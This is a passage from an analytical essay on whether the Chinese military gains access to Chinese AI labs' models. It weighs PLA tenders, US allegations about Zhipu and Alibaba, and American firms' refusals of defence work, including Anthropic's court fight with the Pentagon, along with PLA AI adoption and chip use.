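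A PLA laboratory that requests "DeepSeek-70B" is probably asking for the largest of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The name can mislead, because DeepSeek built that model on Meta's Llama and its weights are therefore partly American.

The same House investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA hospital can likewise use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba.

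A request for proposals shows only that a unit wanted something and had permission to ask for it, not that it received a working system. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but they acknowledge elsewhere that public procurement documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The House committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

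### One cyber range or two?

The requests for cyber ranges are the most worrying in the table. A cyber range is a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computer systems. The Anhui unit wanted one that worked with DeepSeek and could perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July.

The dates suggest two notices. IANS gives no year for the July notice, but its article is from November 2026, so it probably means July 2026, and McFaul and Bresnick could not have described that notice in April. Even if it means July 2025, that notice came four months after the one they described. Both notices could still concern one project, because an army that gets too few bids or changes its requirements publishes a new notice with much of the old wording. Alternatively, two units might have copied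 the same template for separate projects. Neither account settles this, and IANS does not say which unit issued the July notice, so it's safest to count one cyber range and allow for a second.

A training range that can use DeepSeek "and other large models" needs a contractor to connect it to models that are already public. The notices show an interest in using AI for attacks, but they don't suggest that DeepSeek supplied anything special for this.

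### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

The report on Zhipu is different because it describes visits to the company, which aren't needed to download a model. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals interception, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They took the visits as a sign that the bureau has a channel to Zhipu, but only with "moderate confidence", and did not report what the visitors came to discuss.

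If the visitors were who the committees say they were, the military has access to Zhipu's staff that it would not need just to run GLM. That makes the visits better evidence of a direct relationship than tenders are. But the committees are confident only that a channel existed, not about what went through it, which might have been an unreleased model, an engineer's advice or a price list. A military buyer had already asked for GLM in October 2024, so the visits could have been part of an ordinary sale, though a signals intelligence bureau is unlikely to have wanted office software. Officers might also have come to recruit staff, or to ask for help that Zhipu refused.

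The hacking ability of Zhipu's newest open-weight model is an obvious reason for a cyber unit to be interested in the company in particular. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier lab reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete software exploits at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. The US standards institute NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the August visitors saw the model before its release, that would be a case of the first access that Anthropic warned about. This is conjecture, and any head start would have been short because Zhipu then published the weights.

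The public can't examine how the committees learned of the visits. Their annex on Zhipu is less than a page long, and a classified annex follows it. The committees may be using "moderate confidence" as American intelligence reports usually do, to mean that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks strong corroboration. The Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, were also arguing for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and they write in their foreword that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

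On the other hand, the claim specifies a military bureau, a building and a month, which makes it much easier to check or deny than the State Department's claim about unspecified services. A committee inventing the claim would be taking a risk by including such detail. IANS reports no response from Zhipu or the Chinese government. The visits are probably the best public evidence that a leading Chinese lab deals directly with the PLA, but they don't show that the lab gave the PLA anything.

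### Alibaba and the White House memo

In mid-November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo, based on declassified top-secret intelligence, in which officials claimed that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military (the PLA) act against American targets. Alibaba allegedly gave the government and the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, and to "different AI-related services", as quoted in Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). Officials also alleged that details of zero-days (software flaws with no fix yet) had reached the PLA, according to Firstpost's *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (2025).

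The Financial Times could not independently verify the White House memo's claims about Alibaba, according to Taipei Times (2025). The memo gave no details of the American targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). Alibaba called the claims "completely false", and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said they completely distorted the facts.

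Most of what the memo describes, such as payment records, is not an AI advance. Those records may help an intelligence service follow someone, but they have no bearing on whether the PLA gets what Chinese labs discover. The AI services are more relevant. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so a military unit could be using its closed models through an account. If so, Alibaba would be a direct supplier and could know who the customer was. But the PLA would be renting the model without getting its weights or the methods behind it.

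The alleged sharing of software flaws would be the most serious item. If the memo's claim refers to the reports that Alibaba must file with the industry ministry, that legal duty was already public. If Alibaba's staff were passing flaws straight to the PLA, that would be new and hard to reconcile with the company's conduct over Log4j, though it had had four years to change its behavior after being penalized.

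Moolenaar treated the story as confirmation of a general rule. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), he said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over customer data and software flaws, or it would face serious consequences, as its founder Jack Ma had. He inferred what a company must be doing from what the state could do to it, and if that inference were sound, the memo would not be needed as evidence.

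### The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba

The Pentagon keeps a list, which Congress requested in 2021, of what it calls Chinese military companies. In February 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew the new list within minutes without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). It listed Alibaba again on 8 June and did not withdraw that listing.

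This is the main official finding about Alibaba since the memo, but its grounds differ from the memo's. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither ground, as Tang reports them, involves giving the PLA a model, a software flaw or customer data.

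Alibaba sued within weeks. It argued that it has an independent board, holds no military licence and has no relationship with the commission. It also argued that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate." This is a strong reply to the Pentagon's reasoning, which would seem to make any company the ministry supervises a military company. But it doesn't rebut the memo, because a company with an independent board and no military licence could still give the PLA a cloud account. Alibaba also told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). It has not replied to Reuters about military use of Qwen, though it might not know much about that use.

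The courts have not yet decided whether the listing is justified. On 26 October 2026, Alibaba won a narrow preliminary injunction that stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba remains on the list.

Two other cases suggest that a Pentagon listing shouldn't be treated as proven fact. In August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's conclusion about it, and told the lower court to reconsider. The same month another federal court temporarily blocked the listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it won't reveal.

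American agencies have made a separate accusation against all three companies. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had distilled American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". This accusation concerns Chinese labs taking technology from American ones, and the Chinese government could be aware of this without the PLA receiving anything.

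### Why tenders would miss a compelled transfer

An army publishes a tender to make suppliers compete for its money. If the state orders a lab to hand over an unpublished model, there is only one possible supplier and no price to negotiate, so nobody has a reason to publish a tender. The order would probably come from the police or an intelligence body, since China's peacetime laws empower them, not a military unit's purchasing office. Classified purchases don't appear on the public platform either, and an officer writing a public tender can't name a model whose existence is secret.

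A transfer might still leave indirect traces. A military unit might ask for servers whose size doesn't suit any published model, or a contractor might offer a tool that can do something public models can't. Nobody has reported either. Evidence is most likely to come from a person, such as an engineer who has moved abroad or an official who talks to a foreign intelligence service.

The tenders are weak evidence that such transfers are not routine. If the PLA regularly received better models than the public has, its units would probably show less interest in DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. But a secret model would probably go to a few specialised units, such as the cyber bureau whose people visited Zhipu, while hospitals and office networks kept using whatever they could download. So we can learn a good deal about the ordinary army from the public tenders, but very little about the units that would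 benefit most from first access.

| Status | What it consists of | Basis | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | PLA units ask for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax | PLA notices since October 2024 | Open release, usually through an integrator |
| Documented | Private contractors win contracts for DeepSeek-based tools | Award notices that Cheung and Lau studied in 2025 | Integrator |
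| Alleged | DeepSeek provides technology services to PLA institutes | Anonymous US official, June 2025 | Direct support |
| Alleged | Zhipu has a channel to a PLA cyber unit | House committees, November 2026, with moderate confidence | Probably direct contact; content unknown |
| Alleged | Alibaba gives the PLA customer data, AI services and software flaws | White House memo, November 2025; Alibaba denies it | Direct supply, or compelled transfer |
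| Unseen | A lab hands over unpublished weights or methods on the state's orders | No public case | Compelled transfer |

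## American companies that decline defence work

The fourth premise of Amodei's argument compares China with the United States, and the evidence about DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba covers only the Chinese side. American companies have sometimes refused what their own military asked of them, and the best-known refusal of 2026 came from Amodei's company. These refusals could support any of three conclusions, which are easy to run together:

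- Chinese companies may refuse too. If Google can turn down the Pentagon, perhaps DeepSeek can turn down the PLA, and it is too strong to say that the Chinese military will get whatever the labs have.
- American refusals make chip controls more necessary. If American labs hold back and Chinese labs can't, equally good labs would not produce equally strong armed forces, and China would come out ahead.
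- Washington coerces its companies as well, so the contrast between the two countries is one of degree.

The conclusion about chip controls supports Amodei's argument, while the other two weaken it. All three depend on what the American companies refused to provide and whether the Pentagon then had to do without it.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, started in April 2017, that uses machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019. The same month it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international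 norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the programme in 2018 and 2019, but any lasting effect is hard to find. Other companies could also build software to recognise objects in pictures, and Google said it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, a software library that anyone could download.

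Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it and without any public order to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The same competition worries Amodei, but Google had come to see it as a reason to help its own country. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

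### OpenAI's change of rules

OpenAI changed course with less controversy. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when The Intercept noticed that the company had deleted the phrase. OpenAI still banned using its models to develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

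A Chinese analyst could describe OpenAI much as American officials describe DeepSeek, as a civilian lab gradually starting to work for its country's military. The analyst would have better evidence, because OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their contracts. But state control isn't needed to explain what OpenAI did. The Pentagon was a large customer, the political mood had changed, and competitors wanted the same work. Anthropic signed a Pentagon agreement of the same size a month later.

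### Anthropic's two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It shows that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, so the company had not declined defence work in general. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave another court media reports linking its technology to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

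In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noticed that these threats are inconsistent, because the designation treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act treats it as essential. Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns.

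Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

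The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview before giving anyone outside the company access to it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, deployed the model soon afterwards.

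The American government therefore had early access to the model that Anthropic uses to illustrate the danger of a Chinese one, even during a serious public dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave that access voluntarily and announced it as help with cyber defence, which differs importantly from obeying an order from the Chinese Communist Party. But an agency that both protects networks and breaks into them could learn a good deal from the model, whatever Anthropic intended.

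### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. It can't see, alter or switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is running, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She set the designation aside and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

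A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the motive is irrelevant. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the Pentagon will need new versions, even if Anthropic has no switch to turn Claude off. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

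The majority's reasoning leaves American companies more exposed than Lin's does. If the offence was public criticism, a company could protect itself by refusing quietly, but on the majority's view refusal alone can be enough to justify the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic similarly complains in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

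As of December 2026, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with contractors outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was also open in October. A defence bill in Congress would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a July report.

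Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker in practice than the dispute over them suggests, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. A lab in this position has much more control over its next model than over the one it has already delivered, and the fears the Pentagon raised in court were largely about that next model. A Chinese lab that installed a model on a PLA network and then changed its mind would be in the same position.

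### What Washington can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Unlike the strongest parts of China's mobilisation law, it doesn't require a declared emergency. Whether it could force a lab to train a different model is a hard legal question. But for a model already on the Pentagon's machines, the government would only have needed to override a contract clause. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has ruled on whether he could.

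On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Developers in India lost access overnight, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, put the end of the dispute on 30 June. The episode took less than three weeks, far quicker than the lawsuits.

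This order is probably the best example of Washington directly controlling a lab's product, but it is a poor parallel for compelled transfer because it took models away from customers and gave the military nothing. It is closer to the export controls that China drafted in October, which would let ministries decide which models may leave the country. Both governments have shown that they want the power to block exports of a lab's best model.

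Also in June, according to Constantin, a presidential memo required AI vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. A vendor can still decline to sell to the Pentagon under this rule, but it can't easily withdraw a model it has already sold.

American law also allows secret orders. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance demands that it thought unconstitutional, and it lost in a secret court the following year. The court published a redacted ruling in 2009 that left out the company's name. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, did not disclose until 2014 that the government had threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day. The case concerned users' communications, not technology, but it shows that a large American company could resist its government for a long time without the public knowing.

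In 2016 Apple publicly refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock the phone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and said it would fight the court order. The FBI dropped the case after six weeks because somebody else had unlocked the phone, so Apple never had to comply.

### The two systems on five tests

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
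| Can a company refuse in public? | Yes. Google did in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 | No frontier lab is known to have tried |
| Can it go to court? | Yes. Anthropic has won one case and lost one | The intelligence law sets out no way to challenge a demand in court, and the courts answer to the party |
| What does refusal cost? | For Google, one contract. For Anthropic, its Pentagon business and, by its own account, billions of dollars | The fines in the statutes are small. Officials also control licences, listings and travel |
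| Can the state get the same thing from a rival? | Usually, within months | Usually for published models; not for a discovery that only one lab has made |
| Can staff leave or protest? | Yes, though Google fired protesters in 2024 | They can resign, but some need permission to go abroad. No protest against military work is known |

The biggest difference between the two countries is in whether companies can challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon within a week of the designation, and the judge made officials produce their internal papers and then called the government's record "slim". Former military leaders and four technology industry associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Nothing similar has happened in China over a demand from the army or the intelligence services. Even Alibaba, a Chinese company, has won an injunction against the Pentagon in an American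 court, but it seems very unlikely that it could win one against the PLA in China.

Anthropic could sue, but it still lost its Pentagon contracts. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. The courts did much more to protect Anthropic from punishment outside defence work than from losing that work.

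The consequences of refusing are harder to compare. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, and that more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries. By September it claimed the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, a party to the case, and Lin's temporary order of 26 March limited the damage. The company kept releasing models and preparing to sell shares. No known case shows whether a Chinese founder who refused the army would lose far more, including the freedom to travel, or very little because the army could download another lab's model.

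At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if the Pentagon didn't trust Claude, it could stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A company that loses a customer because it won't sell what the customer wants has not been coerced. Trump and Hegseth went much further when they tried to cut Anthropic off from agencies and contractors that had no objection to its terms. Chinese officials also put pressure on companies through business unrelated to what they are requesting.

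American staff have more freedom than Chinese staff, and they use it. According to beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among a group of Google and OpenAI researchers who asked the court for permission to support Anthropic, their competitor. An engineer who disliked OpenAI's Pentagon work could move to Anthropic, or to London. Researchers at DeepSeek have fewer options, and some reportedly do not hold their own passports. In 2018 thousands of Google employees got the company to drop a military contract. But this freedom has limits. When other employees occupied offices in April 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

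### Public refusals by Chinese companies

No Chinese frontier lab is publicly known to have refused a request from the PLA. The closest to a refusal is an early DeepSeek licence that banned military use, a ban most of the company's later releases lack. Google and OpenAI dropped their own restrictions around the same time.

Unitree, a robot maker based in Hangzhou like DeepSeek, has gone a little further. In October 2022 it signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and four other Western companies, pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The signatories added that they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves, so Unitree could sign without criticising the PLA. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with armed robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. The army could have bought them from a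 dealer, which the pledge would not have prevented.

Chinese labs' silence about military work is very weak evidence of whether they cooperate with the army. A lab would stay quiet if the army had never approached it, if it had agreed and had secrecy rules and foreign customers to consider, or if it had refused and didn't want to embarrass officials whose approval it needs for other things. Tencent and Alibaba resisted the central bank over credit data for years, and outsiders learned of it from anonymous sources. A lab stalling on a military request would probably also do so quietly, and the news might never leak.

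Silence from Chinese labs suggests that they can't use publicity to improve their bargaining position. When Amodei published his refusal, he gained support from competitors' staff, retired officers and eventually a judge. A Chinese chief executive who tried this would be publicly challenging the party, and everyone in the industry would know the risk. So a Chinese refusal would most likely be quiet, as when Didi gave the internet regulator its user data in printed form.

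### Whether the Pentagon went without

A refusal delays a military only if no substitute supplier exists. The Pentagon had substitutes in both of the main cases. OpenAI announced a deal with it hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from early March to remove Claude and kept using it in the meantime, so American forces were never without a frontier model. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90 percent of the classified AI work elsewhere and expected to finish that month, which would be a few weeks past the deadline. Switching must have taken money and effort, and some users may have ended up with a model they liked less, since Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

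American labs withhold very little from the military, which weakens the argument that their refusals make chip controls more necessary, even though its logic is sound. Anthropic forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The first has almost no bearing on a war with China. The second does matter, but Anthropic says Claude can't do it reliably. If Anthropic is right, the Pentagon lost nothing of value, and if it is wrong, a competitor's model could probably do it too.

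The argument would be stronger if one lab had a capability that nobody else could offer and kept it from the military. Mythos came close to this in April 2026, although Anthropic shared it with the government. By September, Zhipu had published an open-weight model that was about as good at building software exploits. If Anthropic had refused to share Mythos with the government, the Pentagon could have downloaded the Chinese model about five months later, or used an American competitor's if one had been available sooner. A five-month delay matters a great deal in cyber operations but much less in most other military work. A future lab with a longer lead could impose a longer delay, but the government probably wouldn't wait, since it has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act over two contract clauses.

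There is even less reason to expect Chinese companies to refuse defence work as American ones have done. Google's staff could organise openly and Anthropic could sue, but neither protection is available in the same form in China. American refusals are therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese lab would do. Even if one did refuse, the PLA could usually turn to a competitor, since it already requests "DeepSeek or Qwen" in its tenders. A refusal would matter only if the lab held something unpublished that no competitor had, and in that case the state would have the most reason to insist.

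The contrast between the United States and China is one of degree. The US government has threatened to commandeer a lab's model, tried to cut the lab off from its customers for refusing a contract term, and ordered two of its models off the market. A version of Amodei's argument that assumed only Beijing does such things would be wrong. The difference still matters a great deal to the companies, because an American lab can fight in public and sometimes win, but it matters much less to the armed forces, which in both countries can get frontier AI from some supplier.

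The fourth premise therefore can't rest on the freedom of American companies to refuse defence work. It has to rest on Amodei's claim that China would put more into military uses, or on the judgement that it is safer for the American government to be ahead, because courts can still rule against it. Many people who accept every fact about Anthropic's treatment would still make that judgement.

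## How much the Chinese military gains from a civilian advance

If a Chinese lab trained a better model and the PLA got a copy the same week, the PLA would be no stronger until it put the model to use. Amodei's argument depends on the PLA turning access to a model into better fighting, which takes far longer for some uses than for others.

Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (CSET, September 2026) explains why leading in AI may bring no military benefit. A force must first turn AI into a specific advantage over its opponent, such as finding ships sooner. It then needs what Lohn calls a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage wins despite the enemy's best efforts to prevent it. Either step can fail. Lohn expects AI to give some decisive advantages, but thinks that bottlenecks, countermeasures and limits unrelated to AI will keep them few. One side's lead in AI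 may also be "too small and fleeting" to provide many. This warning is useful but very general, and how far it applies to the PLA depends on what the PLA wants AI for.

### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed public evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It examines the requests concerned with command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar, combine satellite radar with video to track targets, and predict unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, images, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

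Many of the requests were aimed at American strengths, especially submarines, surface ships and satellites. Most had small budgets, often with only three to six months to deliver, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and doesn't expect every project to work. They can't say which projects produced anything usable, or how well the resulting systems perform.

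Only part of this list requires a frontier language model. A sonar classifier, for example, needs recordings of submarines, which DeepSeek has no special supply of. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, the same three researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but betting on incremental gains. If they are right, the PLA's plans depend less on the best Chinese lab than Amodei's argument suggests.

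### From a model to a working system

To make a model useful in the field, the PLA needs secure computers to run it, military data to adapt it, and engineers to connect it to sensors and radios. It also has to test the resulting system, train people to operate it, and find commanders who will rely on it neither too much nor too little.

Hardware is probably the easiest of these. According to Cheung and Lau, Chinese military researchers credit DeepSeek with cutting the computing power needed for advanced reasoning, so that it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Contractors already sell servers of this kind to the PLA.

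Data is harder to get. A 2026 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that military superiority increasingly comes from combining large amounts of varied data with powerful models. A civilian lab supplies only the models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence, summarises a November 2023 article in which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science complained that they had too little text to train a model for intelligence on defence technology, partly because state secrets are difficult to use for training. A model trained on secrets may also repeat them, so fewer people can be allowed to use it.

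Connecting a model to military systems is difficult because ships, aircraft and satellites send data in different formats, over networks that an enemy will try to jam. Some PLA analysts also worry that open-source components could expose code, leak data or let an adversary manipulate the system. They propose several layers of verification, which would make the system safer but slower to introduce.

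The PLA's own tests of DeepSeek were not very reassuring. Besides the over-aggressive target assignments already mentioned, Cheung and Lau report that defence research institutes found the model's response times unpredictable. Its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. For example, if a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 30 trials, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which might be acceptable for sorting documents but hardly for choosing targets.

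These tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better on all of them. But an army has to repeat the tests to find out whether a new model is safer, and the developer's benchmarks don't measure how the model behaves under radio jamming.

Deciding when to trust AI is especially hard for the PLA. Its leaders doubt their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the leaders want AI to support decisions. But an officer who misjudges a battle is also poorly placed to notice the software's mistakes. The researchers warn that relying too heavily on such systems could lead to miscalculation and escalation. An enemy may also attack the model itself, since language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation (CNAS, 2026).

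Military adoption of civilian AI need not take years. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal platform for AI models, 54 days after the order to build it. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, who had made 100,000 custom AI agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). The PLA could presumably spread a chatbot through its offices just as quickly. But these figures measure use rather than fighting power. The American military also faces delays, and the federal process for approving the security of new systems is a major barrier to getting them to troops quickly, according to a summary in CSET's *Reports*.

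The PLA also has to do much of this work only once. A contractor that has connected DeepSeek to a command network can probably replace it with a newer model in weeks, especially if the unit required support for several models from the start. Even if the small experiments of 2023 and 2024 produced little of direct use, they may have shortened the time the PLA will need to adopt the next model. Each new model still needs testing, so adoption will take time where mistakes have serious consequences.

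### Does the PLA need American chips?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued that selling chips to China does little for its armed forces. In a July interview with CNN (2025), Fareed Zakaria asked him whether American chips might "turbocharge" Chinese weapons. Huang answered that the Chinese military would not build on American technology, just as the American military would not build on China's. He said "they simply can't rely on it" because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of supercomputers and did not need Nvidia's chips to build its military.

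Huang sells these chips, so his word alone is weak evidence. His reasoning is plausible for a weapon that the PLA has to maintain and expand for twenty years. It is much less plausible for a research server, because chips that a laboratory has already installed keep working after Washington blocks further sales.

McFaul and Bresnick answered Huang in April 2026, a few months after Washington had opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200. They had found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including both controlled and uncontrolled chips. They describe three in some detail:

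- In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.
- In May 2025 the PLA research laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B also wanted sixteen H100s, which were under export control, for its modelling work.
- In July 2025 a unit wanted a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could be useful for modelling weapons, among many other things.

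These requests show that the PLA seeks American chips, though it might still be able to manage without them. Many of the documents required domestic technology, which suggests that Huang was partly right about the PLA's worries. All three examples also concern research, simulation or rented computing, where losing access to Nvidia would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. The PLA may well be using American chips to develop systems and Chinese ones to run them in the field.

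McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Their evidence is requests for chips, some of which may not have been filled, and they don't give the total number of chips. If suppliers had filled 500 requests averaging sixteen chips each, the PLA would have 8,000 chips, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. Hundreds of laboratories sharing those chips could run a lot of models and train many small ones, but none could train a frontier model with its share.

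Small orders are also hard to stop. Sixteen H100s cost about $320,000 at the $20,000 a chip implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He wasn't talking about the PLA, but a military laboratory that needs sixteen chips can buy from the same market as everybody else. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

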